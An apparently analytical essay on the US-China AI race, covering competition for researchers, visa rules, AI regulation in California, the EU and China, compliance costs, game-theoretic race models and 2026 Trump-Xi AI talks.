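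### Bidding for the same researchers

Few people have led the training of a frontier model, and nobody can quickly teach many more to do it. When one developer hires one of them from another, the total number stays the same.

Suppose two companies each have ten of these researchers. If one hires two more from a university, it leads by two. If it hires them from its rival instead, it leads by four, because the rival drops to eight. Companies therefore have a reason to hire from one another and to pay a great deal to keep their own staff.

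Suppose two companies each employ ten researchers at $2 million a year. One offers the other's researchers $5 million, the other matches the offer, and the first then has to pay its own researchers the same. Each company still has ten researchers, but its annual bill has risen from $20 million to $50 million. Neither has gained on the other, though either would have lost staff by refusing to pay. A rich company may still welcome such a contest if a poorer rival cannot afford to match its pay.

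In 2025 Meta started a bidding contest for researchers. It invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people could expect such sums. Neither is a neutral source on what researchers cost, because Altman had an interest in making Meta look desperate and Bosworth had to reassure staff who had received no such offer.

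Several OpenAI researchers left for Meta that month. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something, and that the company was reconsidering its pay. He does not seem to have mistaken a shortage affecting all developers for a disadvantage specific to OpenAI, because the researchers had gone straight to a competitor.

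People who give their rivals too little weight should, if anything, underestimate the effect of losing researchers to a rival. When two researchers move from OpenAI to Meta, OpenAI loses two and Meta gains two, so OpenAI's position relative to Meta worsens by four. A manager at OpenAI who gives Meta's gain half the weight of her own company's loss will perceive a change of three.

The shared-circumstance effect is more likely to appear when staff leave every developer at once. Suppose that five developers each lose ten researchers to the others and hire ten from them. Each company has as many researchers as before, but its managers know all ten who left and may hear about only the most famous departures elsewhere. They could conclude that rivals are taking talent from them faster than they can replace it. The new hires may not correct this impression, since managers need time to find out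 how good they are.

Researchers have moved in several directions. At least two of Meta's recruits returned to OpenAI before the end of August 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI staff helped found, lost one co-founder to Meta that October and two more to OpenAI in January 2026. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in the field, left Meta around the end of 2025 to start his own company. Losing two or three leaders also hurts a young company more than it would hurt OpenAI or Meta, much as losing ten units of compute is worse for a developer that has only 20.

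The flows between developers are uneven, though. In a 2025 report on hiring, the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to one in Anthropic's favour. A manager at OpenAI or Google DeepMind who believed that the market for talent was hurting her company more than Anthropic would have been right, at least in 2025. A belief at Anthropic that the market was hurting it more than those two rivals would more likely have been an example of the shared-circumstance effect.

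### Pay, compute and visas

The competition between countries for researchers has favoured the United States. Dan Wang writes that American developers can use their larger revenues to attract talented engineers from around the world, including many from China. Besides higher pay, researchers want more compute and the chance to work with other talented people.

These shortages affect one another. A Chinese developer that cannot get enough chips may lose researchers who want to run larger experiments, and anyone who counts only its chips would overlook that loss. Plentiful compute helps American developers recruit, but it helps less if their recruits cannot get visas.

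In September 2025 President Trump introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visa applications for workers outside the country. American employers use these visas to hire skilled foreigners. The fee is 5% of a year's pay for a researcher who earns $2 million, and two thirds for a start-up engineer who earns $150,000. The rule applies to every American employer, but a start-up can reasonably complain that it is at a special disadvantage compared with Google.

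The following month, China introduced a visa for young science and technology graduates who do not yet have a job offer from a Chinese employer. It is unlikely to attract many leading researchers while the United States offers them more money and compute. The American fee could matter more by discouraging young researchers, some of whom would have become the senior staff developers will compete for in several years. An American developer could then correctly say that its government had weakened it against Chinese rivals, but not against other large American developers, which pay the same fee.

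## The argument that regulation would hand the lead to a rival

American companies can fairly say that the visa fee weakens them against Chinese rivals, and many say the same about AI laws. In its March proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI (2025) argued that state laws burden American developers and are harder to enforce against Chinese ones. It added that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", so China would benefit from the uneven burden.

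OpenAI was right about the lead, which Artificial Analysis put at less than three months in mid-2025. When a lead is that short, a delay of a few weeks matters. But a rival's delays matter as much as one's own:

lead after the rules = lead before − American delay + Chinese delay

Suppose that the United States is 93 days ahead, as it was on 3 December 2026, and that a new law delays every American release by 60 days. The lead falls to 33 days if Chinese developers face no delay, but stays at 93 if Chinese rules also delay them by 60 days. The argument therefore depends on regulation delaying Chinese developers less than American ones.

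### State laws and the attempts to override them

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and is much milder. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it leaves out the earlier bill's requirements for safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and a full shutdown capability, as well as its penalties based on the cost of computing.

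OpenAI wanted the federal government to protect developers from state AI laws. It counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures in early 2025 and gave SB 1047 as an example of what federal law should override, although Newsom had already vetoed it. Fortune (2025) noted how often OpenAI invoked China in its proposals.

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate that a federal agency should license the most capable models. In 2025, OpenAI instead proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Wanting one federal law rather than fifty state laws would be consistent with Altman's testimony, but a voluntary partnership is much weaker than a licence.

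Other developers with the same Chinese rivals reached different conclusions. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compared the proposals that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google sent to the White House and found that the companies disagreed about both regulation and how to counter China. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025.

The Trump administration supported preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. Gibson Dunn's *Toward a National AI Policy* (2026) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 and a framework of 20 March 2026, which urged Congress to set a single national standard. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years.

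The draft federal bill would still have regulated developers by requiring twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats came out against it within hours.

The dispute continued into late November, when the privacy group EPIC argued that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). OpenAI had accepted part of this argument, writing in a footnote to its proposals that preemption would require an act of Congress.

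### Europe postpones some of its rules

European companies have made a similar argument about the EU's AI Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* connects the debate to a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, on why Europe was becoming less competitive.

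The European Commission at first refused to delay the law, but a year later the EU postponed part of it. According to Mills (2026), *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, the new deadlines for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, are December 2027 and August 2028. These are 16 and 12 months later than the original deadlines of August 2026 and August 2027.

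The postponement mainly helped companies that build or use AI for particular high-risk purposes. It did much less for the frontier developers racing to build the best model. Their duties began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU*.

### What China requires

China heavily regulates its AI developers. Anyone offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955 applications that run on models already on file, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Each application must display the name and number of the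 model it uses.

AI services in China must not produce anything contrary to "core socialist values", according to Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with both visible notices and data hidden in the file. Mills reports that in 2026 the regulator punished the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules.

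The table compares these requirements with those of the EU and California. The EU entries cover the largest general-purpose models. Their reporting times come from the EU's code of practice, as described in *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. The main source for California is Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Control of information | Safety, security and basic rights | Catastrophes |
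| Before release | Security assessment and filing | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | Public report on the model, including its catastrophic risks |
| After release | Labels on AI-generated content | Reports of the gravest incidents within 2 to 10 days | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger |
| Developers covered | Those serving the public in mainland China | Those selling in the EU whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |

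California's rules are the lightest of the three for most developers. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company with the extra duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York's RAISE Act has almost the same scope.

The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, says that Chinese developers face more regulations than their global competitors. It quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who says that the legal requirements for testing a model before release are "quite different" for OpenAI and Alibaba. Many of the Chinese rules concern censorship, so the extra regulation doesn't make Chinese AI safer. But time spent testing for political answers slows a developer as much as time spent testing for help with weapons.

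Chinese rules have gaps too. They don't apply to tools that a company builds for its own staff, so a developer can train and study a model before it satisfies the censors. Filing also seems to have become easier. The authorities accepted 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024 (about 20 a month), and have since averaged more than 40 a month. These figures leave out companies that gave up or are still waiting.

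### Beijing's own fear of falling behind

China has loosened its rules for fear of losing to the United States. In April 2023, its internet regulator proposed requiring developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which they effectively could not do. Chinese scholars objected in public, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was milder. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese legal scholar, titled an analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a title the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites as a summary of the change.

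The Carnegie Endowment sees a cycle in China's AI regulation, in which Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and relaxes it when it feels weak. Between 2020 and 2022, many in the Communist Party thought China had caught up with the United States in key areas of AI, or even overtaken it. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the government felt able to impose strict rules. Then ChatGPT showed that China was well behind in language models.

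In this case a government seems to have overestimated its position in AI because it judged by the part it was best at. If the pattern holds, believing it was winning would lead China to regulate its developers more, which would partly offset the effect of American rules. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) describes a turn towards comprehensive regulation in September 2026, when Chinese models were close to the frontier.

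However, the cycle covers only a few years, and until 2025 China's economy tended to be strong when its leaders were confident about AI. Beijing may have relaxed its rules in 2023 mainly because growth was weak and many young people were unemployed.

### Which rules reach a foreign rival

The EU's AI Act applies to every company that sells there. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) confirm in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* that this includes American companies, and Chinese ones have no exemption. The Act therefore constrains competitors within the European market largely equally. But OpenAI could leave Europe and keep most of its business, whereas Mistral would lose its home market.

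China's rules constrain Chinese developers more than American ones. A foreign company serving the Chinese public would have to follow them too, but the leading American developers don't offer their chatbots in China. In early 2023 the authorities told Tencent and Ant Group not to give their users access to ChatGPT.

State laws in the United States mostly constrain American developers. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated in the state, so it could in principle apply to Moonshot. But a state attorney general can do little to a company with no staff or property in the United States, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

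Thresholds based on computing power may also favour Chinese developers, who have less of it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel questions whether the EU can keep using such thresholds after DeepSeek reportedly built a strong model with limited computing power. OpenAI was thus largely right that Chinese developers escape American state laws, but they are subject to many rules in China.

### What compliance costs

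The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs for frontier models. It costed the strictest version of the EU's rules then under discussion, assuming that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, an outside evaluation, technical documents and a quality management system. It estimated that GPT-4 had required an investment of €457 million and that compliance for a model like it would cost about €1 million.

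The formula used earlier for lost chips can convert such costs into time. Suppose that a developer's budget is fixed, that compliance takes money away from computing, and that its computing power otherwise grows fourfold a year:

delay in years = log(1 + compliance cost as a share of development cost) ÷ log(4)

The first three rows of the table use The Future Society's estimates. The last uses the highest figure in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might avoid the AI Act's requirements.

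| Model or system | Compliance cost as a share of development cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained with 10^26 operations | 0.07% | 4 hours |
| GPT-4 | 0.22% | 14 hours |
| Model trained with 10^24 operations | 1.34% | 3.5 days |
| Highest estimate for any affected AI system | 17% | 41 days |

A 41-day delay would matter in a race with a three-month lead, but the 17% figure is implausible for a frontier model. *Red Teaming AI Policy* also puts the cost of making a system comply with the law at no more than €400,000, which is 17% of a €2.4 million project but less than 0.1% of what GPT-4 cost. Germany's statistics office estimated that compliance for a high-risk system would cost about $600,000 at the start plus $100,000 a year, which would also be a serious expense only for a small company.

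The Future Society had an interest in finding low costs, since it wanted stricter rules and used the low estimates to argue for them. It also estimated the law's cost from a draft that the EU never adopted. But even if its estimate for GPT-4 is ten times too low, the delay would be only about six days.

American estimates are just as uncertain. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter, which it estimated would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, calculates that this would be 333 hours per company if 15 companies had to report. Industry groups said the figure was far too low, and the head of Pundi X, a cryptocurrency payments company, suggested a cost of up to $815,500 a year per company.

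*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) estimates that training a frontier model in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and projects a cost of one to three billion for a model in late 2027. The Pundi X figure would be less than 0.3% of a $300 million training programme.

Rinehart is right to distrust official estimates. When government auditors reviewed 200 paperwork estimates in 2018, they found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Rinehart asked three chatbots to estimate the time needed for the quarterly reports and got between 280 and 1,140 hours for the first year, but there is little reason to think these estimates are more accurate than the official ones. All of these figures are forecasts, and nobody seems to have published what a frontier developer has spent complying with SB 53 or the AI Act.

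### Delays

Delays could matter more than expense, because a company can't always shorten a regulator's review by spending more. The best figure is for China. *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms*, published anonymously in 2023 under the name L-squared, cites a report that registration could take two to three months, during which one employee spoke to regulators almost three times a week. There seems to be no comparable figure for California or the EU. California requires developers to publish a report before release but doesn't make them wait for a regulator's approval.

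Delaying a model's release also sets a developer back less than delaying research. While the developer waits, it can use the model to write code and help build the next one, though it loses revenue and customer feedback. If Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones, holding a model back would delay those developers too.

Some of the delay blamed on regulation would happen without it. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its launch, and Mondaq suggests that other developers may soon hold back their best models in a similar way to comply with the AI Act. A fair estimate would count only the weeks that the law adds to the time a careful developer would spend on testing.

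### The same complaint in China and Europe

Chinese observers complain that their country's rules hold back its AI developers, much as OpenAI does about American rules. L-squared thought it reasonable to assume that censorship made Chinese models less helpful and honest than Western ones, and called the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI more sensible. The Star reports that when Zhipu applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it told investors that at least six sets of AI rules placed a heavy burden on its business.

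*A Red Flag*, a note published by a Harvard law journal, argued that China chose to slow its generative AI when it adopted its 2023 rules. Seventeen months after the rules took effect, DeepSeek released R1. The rules did not keep China far from the frontier, but the country might have come close to it sooner without them.

Not everyone thinks regulation burdens their own side most. The legal scholar Angela Zhang argued in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* that Chinese companies might have an advantage, since American and European companies faced tougher regulators and more lawsuits. In Britain, the worry is less about losing a race. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that overly strict British rules could deny people the benefits of AI without doing much to reduce global risks.

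### Bias, lobbying or a real difference

American and Chinese developers cannot both be losing ground to each other, but they could both sincerely believe it. Suppose that rules in each country delay releases by 60 days, and that developers give a rival's delay half the weight of their own, a k of one half in the model of the trivia players:

felt change in position = −60 − ½ × (−60) = −30 days

Developers in both countries would feel that regulation had delayed them by a month, although the gap between them had not changed. This is the shared-circumstance effect, and it fits the complaints well.

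A company lobbying for its own benefit would make the same complaints, because lighter rules save it money whether or not its rivals have them too. OpenAI's proposals listed four Chinese advantages. Two of them came from state regulation and copyright rules, in the United States or other Western countries, that OpenAI wanted changed. The list did not compare these with the rules that Chinese developers face. Like the Air Force when it argued for more missiles, OpenAI stood to gain if its rival seemed frightening.

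But OpenAI did not exaggerate what Chinese models could do. It described R1 as at best on par with several American models, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the United States was winning on talent and chips, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. If OpenAI exaggerated anything, it was how much state laws would help China.

The complaints could also reflect real differences. Copyright law may restrict American developers more than Chinese ones, and censorship may restrict Chinese developers more than American ones. European and Chinese companies could both be losing ground to American ones.

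Records of delays would help separate these explanations. If developers in both countries logged how long each finished model waited for release and why, researchers could see which country's rules caused longer delays. If the rules did delay a company more than its rivals, that would be enough to explain its complaint without assuming bias.

Companies' private forecasts would help to identify lobbying. If a company tells legislators that a bill would be ruinous, but its own plans allow two weeks for compliance, it probably doesn't believe what it says in public. Zhipu's warning is harder to dismiss as lobbying because the company was trying to sell shares at the time. But companies tend to list every risk they can think of in share offering documents, since investors may sue over one they left out.

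Researchers could test for bias by asking executives privately how much delay regulation causes their own company and its foreign rivals. They could then give half of the executives accurate information about the rivals' rules, as in the experiment with Italian firms. If those executives stopped feeling at a disadvantage, they had probably just been poorly informed. If they accepted that the delays were equal but still thought they were falling behind, they would be making the same mistake as the trivia players.

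OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023 and for protection from state laws in 2025. Bias alone doesn't easily explain this change. Lobbying could explain it, as could the arrival of a serious Chinese rival between those dates.

### When lower standards weaken a country

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that relaxing safety standards to keep up with China may itself put the United States at a disadvantage. If the armed forces or power companies adopt unreliable AI, it may fail in a crisis or give an enemy a way into their systems.

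American engineers developed formal limits on acceptable risk during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed limiting the risk of death from nuclear power to about 100 per million people a year, which is comparable to the risks of ordinary life. This shows that a country can set safety standards while competing, but not that the standards helped it compete. This argument is also strongest for weapons and infrastructure, and applies less to chatbots.

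Chinese carmakers expected the government to approve new self-driving systems in 2025 and were preparing to mass-produce cars that used them. Then a crash that March killed three students in a Xiaomi car using its assisted-driving mode, and regulators slowed approvals for Xiaomi's competitors as well as for Xiaomi.

Klaassen and McDonald add that people will not use AI they distrust. They cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. They recommend outside evaluation and more openness to close the gap, but attribute much of China's trust to decades in which technology visibly improved people's lives. Better regulation might therefore do little to change American attitudes, at least quickly.

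Even if a country lost a little ground at the frontier, it might not suffer much. *From Turing to Tomorrow* predicts that most of the economic gains from AI will come from using it rather than developing it. A country could therefore regulate its few frontier developers fairly strictly and still benefit, as long as hospitals and factories could easily adopt the resulting systems.

This does not address the complaint that some rules hurt one side more than the other. OpenAI argued that Chinese developers probably already have all the data American developers use and are unlikely to respect copyright. If so, a strict copyright ruling in the United States would hold back only the developers who obey it.

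Exemptions can create similar problems. The Future Society estimates that compliance costs, as a share of investment, are about 19 times higher for a model trained with 10^24 operations than for one trained with 10^26. California therefore has good reason to exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue from its extra duties. But a Chinese developer that sells its models cheaply or gives them away could stay below that threshold while competing directly with OpenAI.

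## Agreements that would limit every developer at once

Most complaints that an AI law helps foreign rivals would lose their force if the law bound those rivals too. No government can impose such a law alone, so the competitors would have to agree on it. Each would compare how well it expects to do with and without the agreement, and one that misjudges its position can get either estimate wrong.

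### A bargain that both sides refuse

Suppose that two countries compete for a prize worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning, and racing costs each of them 20, whoever wins. The race is then worth 30 to each country:

0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30

Suppose two countries are competing for a prize worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning and must spend 20 to race, so racing is worth 30 to each on average. If they split the prize evenly instead, each gets 50, so both should prefer the split. But if each wrongly believes it has an 80% chance of winning, racing looks worth 60, and both refuse a deal that would have left them each 20 better off.

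A little overconfidence doesn't prevent a deal. Each country will accept an even split as long as it puts its own chance of winning at 70% or less. There is some split, though perhaps an uneven one, that both will accept as long as their estimates add up to no more than 140%, because racing would take a total of 40 from them. If racing took only 5 from each country, that limit would fall to 110%. Overconfidence is therefore more likely to block a deal when racing would take less from each country.

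Political scientists have used this kind of mutual optimism to explain wars. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that AI could make such optimism more common. Because AI is hard to count and tests of its abilities are often wrong, two countries might go to war, each thinking it would probably win.

The example assumes that the countries can divide the benefits. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object to treating races for powerful technologies as bargaining over shares, because the winner might gain a great deal of power very suddenly. The other countries have little reason to rely on a promise to share the benefits later if nobody can make the winner keep it.

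### A fair limit that both sides oppose

Pessimism can prevent an agreement too. Suppose the same two countries consider a joint limit on computing power. Each would still compete with a 50% chance of winning, but competing would reduce its payoff by only 5. The limited race would be worth 45 to each country, compared with 30 for the unlimited one.

Now suppose each country thinks mainly about what the limit would do to its own research, and concludes that it would have only a 30% chance of winning. The limited race looks worth 25:

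0.3 × 100 − 5 = 25

Both countries oppose the limit, although it favours neither and would save each of them 15. Their estimates of their own chances under the limit add up to only 60%, as in the trivia games on hard topics.

Pessimism about the race itself has the opposite effect. A country that gives itself a 30% chance of winning the unlimited race values racing at only 10, so it would accept much less than half of the prize to avoid racing.

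A shortage that already exists could make competitors more willing to settle, because each thinks the shortage has hurt its own chances. A proposed limit could make them less willing, because they would face the handicap only if they agreed to it. A boom might also make agreement harder by convincing each competitor that it is winning. These predictions come from experiments on students that did not involve treaty negotiations.

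### When knowing the rival raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which competitors often behave less safely when they know one another's true strength.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

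A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't care which team succeeds.

The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1, calculated from the model's formulas. A higher µ means skill matters more for winning, relative to cutting corners.

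| Maximum capability (µ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability skimps on safety when it is weak. The stronger team always wins, so the winner can be weak and reckless only if both teams are weak, which is fairly unlikely when µ is high.

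When both teams know everything, the leader cuts back on safety if its rival is close behind. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If it were more careful, the other team could overtake it by taking bigger risks.

More information can also make the race safer. If enmity and µ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when both capabilities are public. Halving enmity reduces the 33% in the middle row of the table to 19% and the 42% to 23%. More competitors can make disaster much more likely. With five teams instead of two, the middle row becomes 60%, 67% and 67%.

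### How much a small lead is worth

In that model, the team with the higher score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption, because research involves luck and a weaker competitor sometimes gets there first. In their model of two states, a state's chance of winning depends on its performance lead, which is its capability minus its safety level, compared with the same figure for its rival:

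chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. If m is 0, the winner is random. A state with a lead of 0.5 has a 62% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 95% chance if m is 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises the chance of winning more. As in the earlier model, the race is never more dangerous when states know no one's capability, not even their own, than when each knows its own.

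The value of openness depends on decisiveness. Two states compete less when public information reveals that they are far apart, but both may cut corners when it reveals that they are close. In one set of simulations with high enmity, secrecy was more dangerous than openness when decisiveness (m) was below 6, and less dangerous when it was above 6.

The model also covers races in which the loser tests its technology too. Both states then invest less in safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This version may fit AI better, since a company that comes second can still release a dangerous AI system.

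Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the missile gap. They argue that the United States raced because it privately believed it was behind, and that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. The example supports the model only loosely, because the United States kept building after it learned in 1961 that it was not behind, and because building a thousand missiles is different from cutting corners on a new technology.

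The states in these models choose only how careful to be, so they cannot make treaties. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information could be more useful where agreements are possible, because each state could then make its own behaviour depend on its rival's.

### Wrong beliefs in the same models

Teams in these models may lack information, but they know how capabilities are distributed and reason correctly from that, so they aren't biased. Neither paper covers the case where teams systematically misjudge their relative position, but Armstrong and colleagues' formulas can be used to explore it.

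If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, and each knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level equal to the share of possible teams it believes it is better than. Two average teams that judge their rank correctly both choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If each believes it is better than only 30% of possible teams, both choose 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

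If each instead believes it is better than 80%, the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Overconfidence ruined the bargain, but it makes this race safer because a team that expects to win easily sees less need to take risks.

Overconfidence is dangerous, however, when the rival can see it. Suppose a team is 0.6 ahead but believes it is 0.9 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.9. A rival that knows the true gap can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below 0.3. The chance of disaster is then about 70%, compared with 40% if the leader had judged its lead correctly. The chance is even higher, at 80%, if the leader thinks it is only 0.2 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.2.

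A competitor can also overestimate how much a lead over its rivals matters. If it wrongly believes that a small lead will decide everything, it will cut corners for an advantage worth little. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that American policymakers are making this mistake. They say AI competition has no finish line, and that a leader's discoveries spread quickly through published papers, copied outputs and researchers who change jobs.

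They acknowledge that an AI system able to improve itself could give its owner a lasting lead, but they doubt it would, because returns to research usually diminish and hardware would still be a bottleneck. If they are right, a small lead is not very decisive and the United States has less to lose from openness. But in the models, a government that believes a small lead is decisive will take risks whether or not the belief is true.

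### Agreements in a simulated race

People have also played out AI races in the game Intelligence Rising, in which teams represent governments and technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of three facilitators who had run 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

Teams often reached very powerful AI at about the same time, so a strategy that depended on being the only winner was risky. Companies tended to stress safety to governments but neglect it internally. When one bloc seemed about to win, the other often used military force to stop it. Good outcomes almost always required competitors to coordinate.

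Coordination was hard, though. Companies usually cooperated only when governments made them, and players often used deception even after agreeing to slow down and focus on safety. The facilitators came to think that a successful agreement between states must guarantee each side's independence and values. This fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, because a country that can keep its way of life after losing has less reason to fear its rival's success.

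The facilitators also noticed that American players struggled to switch quickly between playing presidents from opposing parties. If people find it hard to take the view of a politician in their own country, they may find it even harder to judge how the Chinese or American government would see a limit.

These observations are weaker evidence than the experiments. Nobody asked the players to estimate their chances of winning, so the games cannot show whether the agreements failed because players misjudged their positions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and its rules may have made some of these outcomes more likely.

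### The summits between Trump and Xi

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After the September summit in Washington, the American trade representative said there were no new AI developments (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The two governments agreed only to continue a dialogue on AI and to discuss how to notify each other about incidents. The CBS News headline *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* makes this sound more settled than it was.

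Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

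The clearest result was an agreement between Trump and Xi, described by Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work.

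Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* that Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That may be why the two sides could reach it. Keeping a person involved in a decision to attack doesn't slow the training of the next model, so a leader anxious about the AI race can accept it without feeling he has lost ground. The requirement could still slow a country's military somewhat, and neither side has said how it would check the other's compliance.

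Limits on the AI models themselves would affect the race directly, and the two leaders' positions on such limits match their countries' ranks. Trump, whose country is ahead, opposes common rules, while Xi, whose country is behind, asks for cooperation. Each might be judging his interests correctly. Xi might also sincerely fear accidents, and Trump might oppose international rules even if his country were behind.

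In May, Trump cancelled a signing event for an order on the most advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) quotes him explaining that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". He eventually signed an order that set up a voluntary collaboration with American companies.

Like OpenAI's complaint about state laws, this argument is stronger against a rule that affects only American developers than against one that delays Chinese developers just as much. If Trump opposes both kinds of rule because he thinks mainly about how each would affect American companies, he is making the same mistake as the trivia players. His public remarks are not enough to tell whether that is his reason.

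### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding". In December the companies and the administration set deadlines for four of its main goals, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), which describes the accord as nonbinding. The companies are due to hire auditors by the end of the year, then set control standards and hold board reviews in January, according to Stan.

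All five American frontier developers, or their parent companies, made the same promises, so the Accord is close to a shared constraint on them. It does not cover Moonshot, DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer. Hiring an auditor is unlikely to shorten a three-month lead by much, though an American company could still complain that leaving out Chinese developers helps China.

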